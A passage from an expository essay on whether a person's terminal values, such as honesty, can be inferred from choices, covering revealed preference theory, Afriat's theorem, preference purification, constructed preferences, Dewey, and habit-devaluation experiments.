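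Choices have several advantages over talk. Other people can observe them. They also involve giving something up. The woman lost her bonus by reporting the mistake, whereas she could tell her colleague that honesty matters more to her than money without losing anything. And people find it harder to flatter themselves about what they have done than about what they value. A man may sincerely believe that he puts honesty first and still pad his expenses every month, and his expense claims are better evidence of his values than his belief is.

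An economist can also study choices without a theory of motives. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, after long deliberation, on impulse or from a sense of obligation, and that psychologists disagree about how these processes work. An economist doesn't have to settle that disagreement to look for a consistent pattern in the choices. Researchers have applied the same methods to rats and pigeons.

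### Samuelson's idea and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which many economists thought nobody could measure, by replacing it with a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the other on a day when she could have afforded the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer chains of purchases. He showed that these conditions have the same implications for demand as the assumption that shoppers rank bundles by preference (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Economists had set out to eliminate preferences, but these conditions gave them tools for inferring preferences from purchases.

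Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and milk costs £2 a pint, and a man spends £5 on one loaf and two pints. The following week bread costs £2 and milk costs £1, and he spends £5 on two loaves and one pint. In each week, the bundle he bought in the other week would have cost only £4, so he could have bought it and had £1 left. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, and if he always wants more of both goods, no single ranking can explain what he bought.

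Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that inconsistencies of this kind are the only obstacle to explaining a finite list of purchases by a ranking. Suppose that on occasion *i* the prices are *p*ᵢ, all above zero, and the person buys the bundle *x*ᵢ. Write *p*ᵢ·*x* for what a bundle *x* would cost at those prices. Then *x*ᵢ is revealed preferred to *x*ⱼ if *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ, and strictly so if *x*ⱼ would have been cheaper. In the form economists now use, Afriat's theorem states that the following are equivalent:

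- Some utility function *U*, which rises with the amount of each good, gives every *x*ᵢ the highest utility of any bundle costing no more than *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ.
- Whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ is not strictly revealed preferred to *x*ᵢ.
- There are numbers *u*ᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every *i* and *j*, *u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ).

The theorem requires *U* to rise because a function that gave every bundle the same score would fit any purchases at all. In the inequalities, *u*ᵢ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *i*, and λᵢ is roughly what another pound would have been worth to the buyer that day. For the man's two purchases, the inequalities are

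*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + λ₁(4 − 5) = *u*₁ − λ₁

*u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + λ₂(4 − 5) = *u*₂ − λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Suppose instead that he had bought the bundles the other way round, so that each week he bought more of whatever was cheaper. He would have spent £4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost £5. These purchases are consistent, and the inequalities hold if both *u*s are 4 and both λs are 1. Afriat also showed how to build a utility function from such numbers. The utility of a bundle *x* is the lowest value of *u*ᵢ + λᵢ(*p*ᵢ·*x* − *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ) across all occasions *i*. For *a* loaves and *b* pints, this is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*.

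The product *a* × *b* explains the same two purchases equally well, but it ranks one loaf and one pint above four loaves and no milk, while Afriat's function ranks them the other way. The two purchases aren't enough to determine which ranking is right. More purchases at other prices would narrow the possibilities, so economists like to have many observations before predicting what someone will do in a new situation.

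An economist can look for inconsistencies in what a person gives up for honesty, even though honesty has no market price. Suppose the woman loses £300 by reporting a mistake in March, then hides a similar one in June to keep £100. If reporting means the same to her both times, her preferences are circular, because she prefers reporting to £300, £300 to £100, and £100 to reporting.

### Menus, commitments and beliefs

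The economist Amartya Sen argued that seemingly inconsistent choices may be reasonable. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a guest who would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. Had there been two, she would have taken one. Her choices look inconsistent to an observer who knows only what was on offer, but in both cases she wants fruit and dislikes taking the last piece.

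Sen had raised a different objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, her welfare and her idea of what ought to be done. He distinguished sympathy, in which a person is herself better or worse off because of what happens to others, from commitment, in which she acts on a principle even though she expects to be worse off. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he has. The second boy assumes that the first would choose the apple he most wanted, but the first would have taken the small one out of politeness.

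This is a serious problem for economists who want to measure welfare, but less so for someone looking for terminal values, since a person can value keeping a principle for its own sake. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines preference broadly enough to include commitments. In his account, a person prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher after considering everything they think is relevant to its value. Under this definition, the woman's choice does reveal a preference for reporting the mistake, but an observer can't tell from it whether she acted on principle or expected to feel better afterwards.

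Hausman's own objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas but passes over an apple because he wrongly thinks it is wax. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about him.

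Mistaken inferences about honesty are harder to spot, because people's beliefs about being found out are rarely visible. Perhaps the woman reported the mistake in March because she expected an auditor to find it, and in June she knew no auditor was coming. An economist who saw only the March choice might conclude that she valued honesty for its own sake, when she was afraid of being fired.

### Replies to the objections

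A defender can answer both the menu and the belief objections by describing the options more fully. Taking an apple and taking the last apple are different options, and Sam chose what he believed was avocado cream. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists therefore need to know something about people's beliefs. She calls this a limited mentalism and argues that it is compatible with treating preference itself as a pattern of choice. As Beck explains Thoma's proposal, an option's description has to fit what the person believes about it, and should include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the person's choice.

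Beck objects that the second requirement implicitly reintroduces motives, because the person's choice would change with a feature only if she cared about it. Finding out which features to include therefore means finding out what her preferences track. This seems to weaken the claim that economists can leave motives out entirely. But an observer could discover that a feature matters by varying it and watching what she does, without knowing *why* it matters. Beck's point is encouraging for someone trying to learn what the person values, since it implies that a good description of her options already contains information about her concerns.

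An observer can also describe options too finely. If he always treats "reporting in March" and "reporting in June" as different options, the woman can never be inconsistent, and he can learn nothing from her choice in one month about her choice in another. He has to decide which differences count, and he will be tempted to count whichever ones make her look consistent.

Defenders of revealed preference also have to say how preferences explain anything. If preferring to report just *is* choosing to report, then "she reported the mistake because she preferred to" means only that she reported it because she reported it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. She recommends the view that a theory explains by bringing many facts under one pattern, so it need not name the cause of each choice.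 Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold instead that preferences are real states that we can't observe directly, like electrons in physics.

In her 2021 paper, Thoma gives another reason to keep relying on choices. She imagines someone who drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting because coffee makes her nervous. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and cover every other circumstance that would change her mind. Thoma doubts that people have such detailed preferences in their minds. She thinks they have broader desires, such as a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. She therefore treats the detailed ranking as a summary of choices, from which an observer may be able to infer the broader desires.

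Beck thinks that the whole mechanism behind the choices can count as the preference, whether or not the person is conscious of it. In his example, we have watched the coffee drinker only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we saw, but it would be wrong about the mechanism, which switches to tea before a meeting. We could make the same mistake about the woman if we had watched her only when lies were likely to come out. Beck's view seems the better one for finding someone's values, because we want to know what she would do in cases we haven't seen, and that depends on the mechanism that produced the choices we have seen.

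### What economists do about mistakes

Even when people have full descriptions of their options, their choices often conflict for reasons they themselves would call irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked what sums they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. People's stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains may explain the gap, but we can't infer from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

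In another study, Read and van Leeuwen let workers pick a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Here too the choices conflict, and they don't show which one better reflects what a worker wants.

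Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options despite such conflicts. They separate the objects a person chooses among from ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice or the way the options are presented. They call *x* unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any of these conditions. Suppose a worker orders an apple after lunch and a Mars bar in the late afternoon, but never orders a rice cake when either is available. Bernheim and Rangel would rank both the apple and the Mars bar above the rice cake and leave the two unranked against each other. This ordering may have gaps, but they prove that under weak assumptions it contains no cycles.

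An analyst can fill some of the gaps by discarding choices made under suspect conditions, such as when the person was confused or being manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel treat this step as optional and want good reasons for each deletion. They discuss someone who picks one option in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, and others the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't determine which view is right from the pattern of choices. If the woman promised herself in January to report every mistake and then hid the one in June, an economist who discards either choice is already relying on a view about which was really hers.

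Bernheim and Rangel's suggestion for separating objects from ancillary conditions also works poorly for honesty. They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the object. Who is choosing would change, so that counts as a condition of choice, which an analyst can set aside. But the woman may care specifically about whether *she* deceives the client. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to draw the line differently, and analysts would have to do so for values like hers.

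Other economists try to correct for mistakes in people's choices and recover the underlying preferences, an approach called preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler ask what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Yudkowsky and others ask an idealised self a similar question, but the economists usually start with data. Kőszegi and Rabin, for instance, infer a gambler's beliefs about the odds from his bets, then work out how he would have bet if he had known the true odds.

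Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker apply the idea to a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers conflict. Bleichrodt and his colleagues suggest fitting a model to her answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both distortions and follows the preferences that remain.

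Correcting choices for mistakes works well when everyone agrees on what the mistake is. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that customers who pay more than they need to for the same electricity are making a mistake. Separating error from value is much harder when the choice is moral. An accountant may think it worse to take £100 from a client than to fail to save him £100. Her choices could look just like those of someone with an excessive fear of losses, and an economist who corrected for that would remove something she values.

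### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's faults in detail, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

Correcting a person's errors of reasoning need not reveal a single fixed ranking of their options. "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" illustrates this with an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. The paper compares him with an imaginary man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner might notice the influence of the cake's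 position and resist it. But if he likes cake and fruit about equally, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. Consistent preferences can then be a standard for the person even if they don't already exist inside her.

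Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also thinks the best version of purification needs no inner agent. It looks for the preferences a person *would* have if she were rational, given the desires she already has. Her objection is that those desires may not determine an answer. She imagines someone comparing three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
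| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

Suppose a man choosing among flats C, D and E prefers whichever of any two has more advantages. He prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. To be consistent, he must give up one of these preferences, but his desires may not determine which. An economist who decided for him would be inventing a preference. Thoma points out that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem because they allow options to remain unranked.

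Some psychologists go further and hold that people often construct their preferences as they choose. Thoma's argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it is compatible with people having definite terminal values. The woman may have no exact sum at which she would stop reporting her mistakes, so she might report at £300 one month and not the next. She could still value honesty for its own sake, just as the flat hunter certainly cares about space and nature without having a fixed rate of exchange between them.

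### An ordering without reasons

When the method works, it produces a ranking of the person's options, perhaps with gaps, and often a utility function that predicts further choices. It does not show why the person ranks the options that way. An economist would assign the same utility function over the options to the woman who cares only about trust and the woman who cares only about honesty, as long as concealment puts trust at risk.

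The economist might learn more by watching the women in situations where trust is not at stake, although how far any set of choices can separate ends from means is disputed. Thoma herself says that we reach satisfactory explanations of this kind only indirectly, by inferring broader desires from the pattern of preferences. To do that, the economist must first think of trust and honesty as possible reasons, then find choices where the two would lead to different actions. If he has seen the women only in ordinary months at the office, he may predict every report correctly and still not know what either would do about a mistake that nobody could discover.

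## The view that there is no fixed set of terminal values to find

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the common assumption that a person either values something like honesty for its own sake or doesn't, even if she finds it hard to tell which. John Dewey thought that people revise their ends as they work out how to reach them, so no end is final in every situation. Several psychologists believe that people form many of their preferences only when asked for them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that some values look terminal only because a person has built so many others around them.

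### Dewey on means and ends

Dewey set out his view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and several earlier works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he distinguished prizing a thing from appraising it. To prize something is simply to be drawn to it, as a child is to ice cream. People begin to appraise what they prize when something goes wrong. A woman who gets a stomach ache whenever she eats ice cream has to consider what would happen if she gave it up, took pills or bought a lactose-free kind. She may come to want lactose-free ice cream, which she had never wanted before.

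Dewey thought that people work out their ends and means together, although they usually suppose that they choose an end first and then look for the means. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would reach across is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. By the time she has worked out how to get to the lake, she no longer wants to go. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what reaching it would take and what would follow.

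This example is compatible with fixed terminal values. The walker may want to see the lake as much as before, but want more strongly to avoid breaking a leg. Similarly, the brother in Yudkowsky's example still cared about his sister when he withheld the penicillin.

The encyclopedia's example of a man buying a suit is more of a challenge. He usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. He can't tell how much style should matter until he has looked at the suits and thought about how he will use one. If style matters to him only because employers like it, his terminal values haven't changed. But Dewey thought such deliberation also changes what people prize. After paying attention to style, the man may come to like it for itself, as people admire a finely balanced tool.

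Dewey accepted that people prize things for their own sake. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his 1916 book *Democracy and Education*, he wrote that arithmetic, as much as poetry, should at some time be a good that pupils appreciate on its own account. He thought we treat studies as means to something else when we compare their values. On his view, "means" and "end" describe how a person regards something at a given time, and the same thing can be both.

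Perhaps the woman with the accounts just felt that she had to report her mistake. When her colleague calls her foolish, she starts to appraise her honesty, and thinks about the bonus, the client and the sort of person she would become by keeping quiet. Dewey wouldn't expect this to reveal exactly how much she valued honesty before, because thinking about it may change how much she values it. In a passage that McDonald quotes, he instead measures the value of an end to a person by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means". By that measure, she doesn't value honesty very much if she never checks her figures, even if she calls it precious.

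### Preferences made on request

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) borrows a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences are like the third umpire's calls.

His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which a person ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when putting a price on each. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents. They offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

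- P bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- $ bet: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

On average, the two bets pay the same:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Participants first chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but asked a higher price for the $ bet about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% still asked more for the $ bet.

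Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a man prefers the P bet but says the P bet is worth 8 chips to him and the $ bet 12. If he means this, an experimenter can sell him the $ bet for 12 chips, exchange it for the P bet, which he prefers, and buy the P bet back for 8. He is now 4 chips poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Slovic reports that some participants did stick to their answers.

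In Slovic's explanation, people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually imprecisely, but they pay more attention to the probabilities when they choose. The large prize in the $ bet would then count for more in the price than in the choice. In a later study that supports this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

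Some economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible problems and designed their own experiments to avoid them, but they still found reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman then offered people a sum of cash between their two prices and asked them to choose between it and each bet. In 90% of the reversals, people's choices were consistent with one another but not with their prices. The other 10% involved circular choices. Tversky and his colleagues did not assume that the choices showed the true preference and the prices were mistaken.

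People also reverse their preferences about more serious matters. In one study, 67% of participants chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that they can find nobler reasons for wanting clean air.

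The honest woman might reverse her preferences in the same way. If someone asked her to choose between reporting a harmless mistake and keeping £300, she might think about her reasons and choose to report it. If someone asked for the smallest sum that would keep her quiet, she might think in pounds and say £200. Her first answer implies that honesty is worth more than £300 to her, but her second implies that it is worth only £200, and it isn't obvious which answer an economist should believe.

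If people make up their preferences as they answer a question, whoever asks it has some influence over those preferences. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this worry about medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient is supposed to respect the patient's preferences, but may be helping to create them. An interviewer who keeps asking someone why honesty matters could also be helping to create that person's preferences.

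A person who can't name any terminal values may still have some. In *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a blogger describes stammering when friends asked about terminal goals, then going away to try to think of some. The blogger felt that claiming such goals would be lying, yet had stayed in jobs and friendships out of loyalty, even when they didn't seem the best use of time, and wanted to go on being loyal. Loyalty may have been one of the blogger's terminal values, or the blogger may have valued it as a useful guide to decisions.

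### Values that others depend on

Ngo compares values to genes, and says that there are no terminal genes. Suppose a biologist tried to divide genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which the others serve to pass on. She might classify the genes for chlorophyll as terminal, because plants depend on them so heavily that they hardly ever change. Her theory would make some correct predictions, since other genes tend to evolve in ways that help to pass these on. But the chlorophyll genes hardly ever change because they evolved early and later genes evolved to work with them, so a mutation that replaced them would probably break much of what came later.

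Ngo thinks people's values develop similarly. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies for pursuing them. Some of these strategies become values themselves, and the child then finds strategies for pursuing those. An observer can describe which values have power over others and which are easiest to replace without calling any of them terminal. Suppose the woman first told the truth to avoid punishment, then made friends who rely on her word and took a job that requires honesty. Honesty may now feel basic to her because she could hardly give it up without changing the rest of her life.

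This comparison explains why some values are hard to give up, but, as the example of money showed, such values needn't be terminal. We can also ask whether the woman would still want to be honest if nothing else she valued depended on it, a question that makes no sense for a gene. The example of the undiscoverable mistake is meant to test this.

*Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He is out of cocoa powder, so he goes to get some. He wouldn't mind if his oven melted after the cake was done, but if it melted just after he bought the cocoa, he would no longer have any use for the cocoa.

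Ngo could reply that hardly any human values are as purely instrumental as the baker's wish for cocoa. A new goal may affect a person in ways that go beyond its original purpose, just as someone hired for a single task also gains some influence over how the company works. This seems true of some goals, but others remain only means, since many people work for years at jobs they never come to love. Some goals are also ends from the start, as when someone loves a pastime the first time they try it.

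### Making an end more specific

Some philosophers think people have ends but must still work out what those ends consist of. Aristotle is often translated as saying that we deliberate about means, not ends. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962).

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1976) argues that Aristotle thought people deliberate about the parts of an end and what would count as achieving it, as well as the means to it. A man who wants to be a good father, for example, has to decide what a good father would be like before he can look for the most efficient way to become one. Wiggins reads Aristotle as saying that this is partly an intellectual problem, which people solve by practical wisdom.

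Richardson (1994) turned this idea into a theory of how people can choose their ends rationally. Specifying an end means making it more concrete, for example by going from "be a good father" to "be at home when my children need me". His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, applies this to ultimate ends, which he defines as ends that people value solely for their own sake. He asks how people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. Their other ends help them choose a specification, although those ends may conflict. Richardson also uses examples to answer a sceptic who says that ordinary people never deliberate about an ultimate end because philosophers invented the idea.

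Suppose that before her mistake the woman sincerely says she values honesty for its own sake, but has never thought about whether honesty requires her to speak up when her own error has misled someone. She first considers defining honesty as never saying anything she believes is false, which would allow her to keep quiet. But she also cares about being fair to clients, who rely on her figures, and about doing her job well.

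At the other extreme, she could take honesty to mean telling people everything, but then she would have to reveal her colleagues' private affairs, and she also values discretion. She decides that honesty includes correcting any false belief a client holds because of her. This fits her other ends better than either extreme, so she reports the mistake.

Reporting the mistake is now part of what honesty is for her, not a means to it. Fairness and discretion helped her decide what honesty includes, but she doesn't have to value honesty for their sake. A week earlier, though, there might have been no true answer to whether her terminal values required her to report such a mistake.

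### Does reasoning about means need a fixed end?

The usual objection to Dewey is a version of the regress argument. If we judged everything by what it leads to, we would have nothing to judge those consequences by. Dewey accepts that appraisal has to stop somewhere, at what he calls "the brute act of holding something dear". At the ditch, the walker acts on her wish to avoid injury without questioning it. She may question it another day, if it keeps her from learning to ski.

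She needs to hold something dear each time she deliberates, but not necessarily the same thing, just as chains of ends don't all have to stop at the same place. The objection therefore works against anyone who denies that people ever treat something as an end in itself, but not against Dewey's claim that no end is final in every situation.

Ngo's account also withstands this objection, since early values guide a child's choice of later ones. At each stage some value has to serve as an end, but it could be a different one at another stage. Richardson's account withstands it too, because a person who specifies an end already has one to start from.

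The objection rules out an extreme version of the constructed-preference view, in which people want nothing until somebody asks. The gamblers in Las Vegas presumably wanted to win chips however Slovic and Lichtenstein put the question, since otherwise they would have had no reason to pay attention to the prizes or the probabilities. But they could still have worked out on the spot how to weigh the two against each other.

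### How far the instability reaches

Psychologists have shown that some preferences are unstable, but it doesn't follow that all of them are. Slovic limits his claim to judgments about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people must "sometimes" construct their preferences on the spot. Simon (2008) likewise describes people as often, rather than always, unsure what they prefer.

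Preference reversals can also disappear. Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated them in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. The traders may have discovered what they already wanted, or they may have learned to give consistent answers to avoid the penalties.

The reversals mostly concern how much of one good thing people would give up for another. None of the experiments Slovic reviews tested whether people value anything for its own sake. People who give conflicting answers about how much to spend on saving lives may care about saving lives throughout. Likewise, the woman can value honesty for its own sake even if there is no exact amount of anything else she would give up for it.

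Dewey's view is also weaker as a claim about what people value. The ditch makes the walker give up her trip to the lake, but it wouldn't make a father love his child any less if the child were drowning there. Dewey says we should hold every value judgment provisionally, because circumstances change and there are always ways of living we haven't tried. That is a good reason to keep our values open to question, but someone can question a value all her life and never give it up.

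Ngo's account can better answer this reply, because it implies that values with many others built around them will be stable. But then we can look for those stable values. If the woman would still tell the truth when none of her other values was at stake, then honesty is a terminal value for her by the ordinary definition, however it began.

Richardson's account also still holds, since a person can keep valuing honesty for its own sake while unsure what it includes. This gives the woman a reason to treat her reactions to unfamiliar cases with some caution. If someone asks whether she would correct a client's false belief when she had done nothing to cause it, she may answer sincerely while deciding the question for the first time.

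## Do human minds keep ends and means apart?

Yudkowsky's penicillin model separates what the decision-maker wants from what they believe. If human minds worked like this, there would be a definite fact about whether the woman with the accounts values honesty for itself, even if it were hard to discover. But she may have first wanted honesty as a means and later come to want it as an end, perhaps so gradually that for years it was partly both. Or her mind may have stored a value for honesty without recording where that value came from.

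### How a means can become an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But people come to associate it with the things it buys, and many end up wanting it for itself, often intensely. Mill thought that people likewise start out wanting virtue as a means to happiness and can come to love it for its own sake, as a part of their happiness.

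Mill needed the phrase about parts because he also held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Moore attacked this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, as a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a miser's coins are not part of anyone's pleasure. Moore's objection is serious for Mill's theory of value, but it doesn't affect his account of human psychology. If a miser wants money for itself, money is one of his terminal values, whether or not we call it part of his happiness.

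The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made this kind of change the basis of a theory of personality. He argued against psychologists such as Freud and William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he thought they stop depending on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, is now a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. Another is a workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though nobody praises his high standards any more and they cost him money. The woman who gave up her bonus may be like this workman.

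In experiments Allport also cited, rats that had learned a habit only when hungry often performed it when full. In a study by Olson, rats scratched at an irritant on their ears, and a month later, when their ears had healed, they still made far more cleaning movements than other rats. Allport's principle was broad enough to include tics, phobias and stammering, but a motive can outlive its cause without becoming a new end. A man with a phobia of trains would be glad to lose it. A mother who first cared for her baby only because she feared the neighbours' gossip, and then came to love him, has acquired a new end, and she would be horrified at the thought of losing her love.

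McDougall objected that if habits could turn into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet nobody walks or gets dressed just for the sake of it. Allport replied that only skills people are still perfecting become motives. A child who is learning to dress does it for its own sake and loses interest once it is easy, while people stay interested in art, science and love for life because nobody ever perfects them. This explains the workman better than it explains honesty. An adult who finds it easy to tell the truth has little left to perfect, so Allport's theory implies that her honesty should interest her no more than getting dressed does, yet she may care about it a great deal.

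### How a mind could store worth

Theories of learning offer a more exact account of how an action can outlast its purpose. Suppose that a mind keeps a number for each action, which estimates how much reward the action brings. Each time the person acts, the number moves part of the way towards the reward they actually got:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. For example, a boy's parents praise him whenever he owns up to something. If the praise is worth 10 to him and α is 0.1, the value of owning up rises from 0 to 1 the first time, to 1.9 the second, and to about 8.8 by the twentieth.

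Then he leaves home, and nobody praises him for owning up. The stored value is still 8.8, and it falls by a tenth each time he owns up without praise, first to 7.9 and then to 7.1. After 20 occasions in all, it is about 1.1. That could take decades if he rarely has anything to own up to.

In a fuller version of the rule, the reward also includes the stored value of the situation the action leads to. Money can then acquire a high value because it regularly leads to things that already have a high value, even if nobody enjoys the banknotes themselves. This is close to what Mill meant by association.

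A cached value is a stored estimate of how good something is, based on past results, that a mind uses without working out the consequences again. Learning of this kind is called model-free, because it needs no model of what leads to what. A model-based learner uses such a model to work out the consequences of each action, so it can change course as soon as it learns that a result has become worthless. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) describe a similar contrast between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. A learner driver, for example, plans every manoeuvre, while an experienced one changes gear without thinking about it.

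Terminal values also fit into this picture, as part of the reward. If owning up had itself become worth 4 to the boy, its stored value would level off at 4 after he left home instead of falling towards zero. For the first few years, though, an observer might not be able to tell which was happening.

### Does an action continue when nobody wants its result?

Psychologists can test whether an action still depends on its result by making the result worthless. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them the food together with a drug that made them sick. When he returned them to the lever, it no longer delivered food, so they couldn't learn anything new by pressing it. Rats with only moderate training pressed less than before, presumably because they knew the lever was for getting food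 and no longer wanted the food. Rats with extensive training kept pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

Researchers usually say that the sight of the lever and the cage triggers these rats' pressing. It would be strange to conclude that the rats had come to value pressing levers for its own sake. So an action that continues after its purpose has gone may not reflect any value, and people may do some honest things in the same way. A clerk who has logged every error for twenty years may log the next one before she thinks about it.

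Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), reported that people also form such habits. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips. One group trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other trained for six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the task for three minutes without receiving any snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group pressed for it about as much as for the other.

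De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce habits in people by giving them more training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and then the experimenters disconnected one of the electrodes. Two others, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure but without the scanner. In Amsterdam, the three-day group had pressed the buttons more than 11,000 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100 times, yet both groups pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, by a similar amount. The three-day group did agree more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to. An action can therefore come to feel automatic while still depending on its result.

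Longer training may still have an effect despite these failures. De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day that they didn't need to work for food they didn't want. They also suggest that the noise and stress of the scanner may have encouraged habits in the original study, and they mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

Later studies have made the original result look less secure. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses two more replications, one across several laboratories and one in a scanner. Neither found that extra training made any difference. The researchers who ran them noticed that most participants in both groups hardly changed their behaviour, and concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

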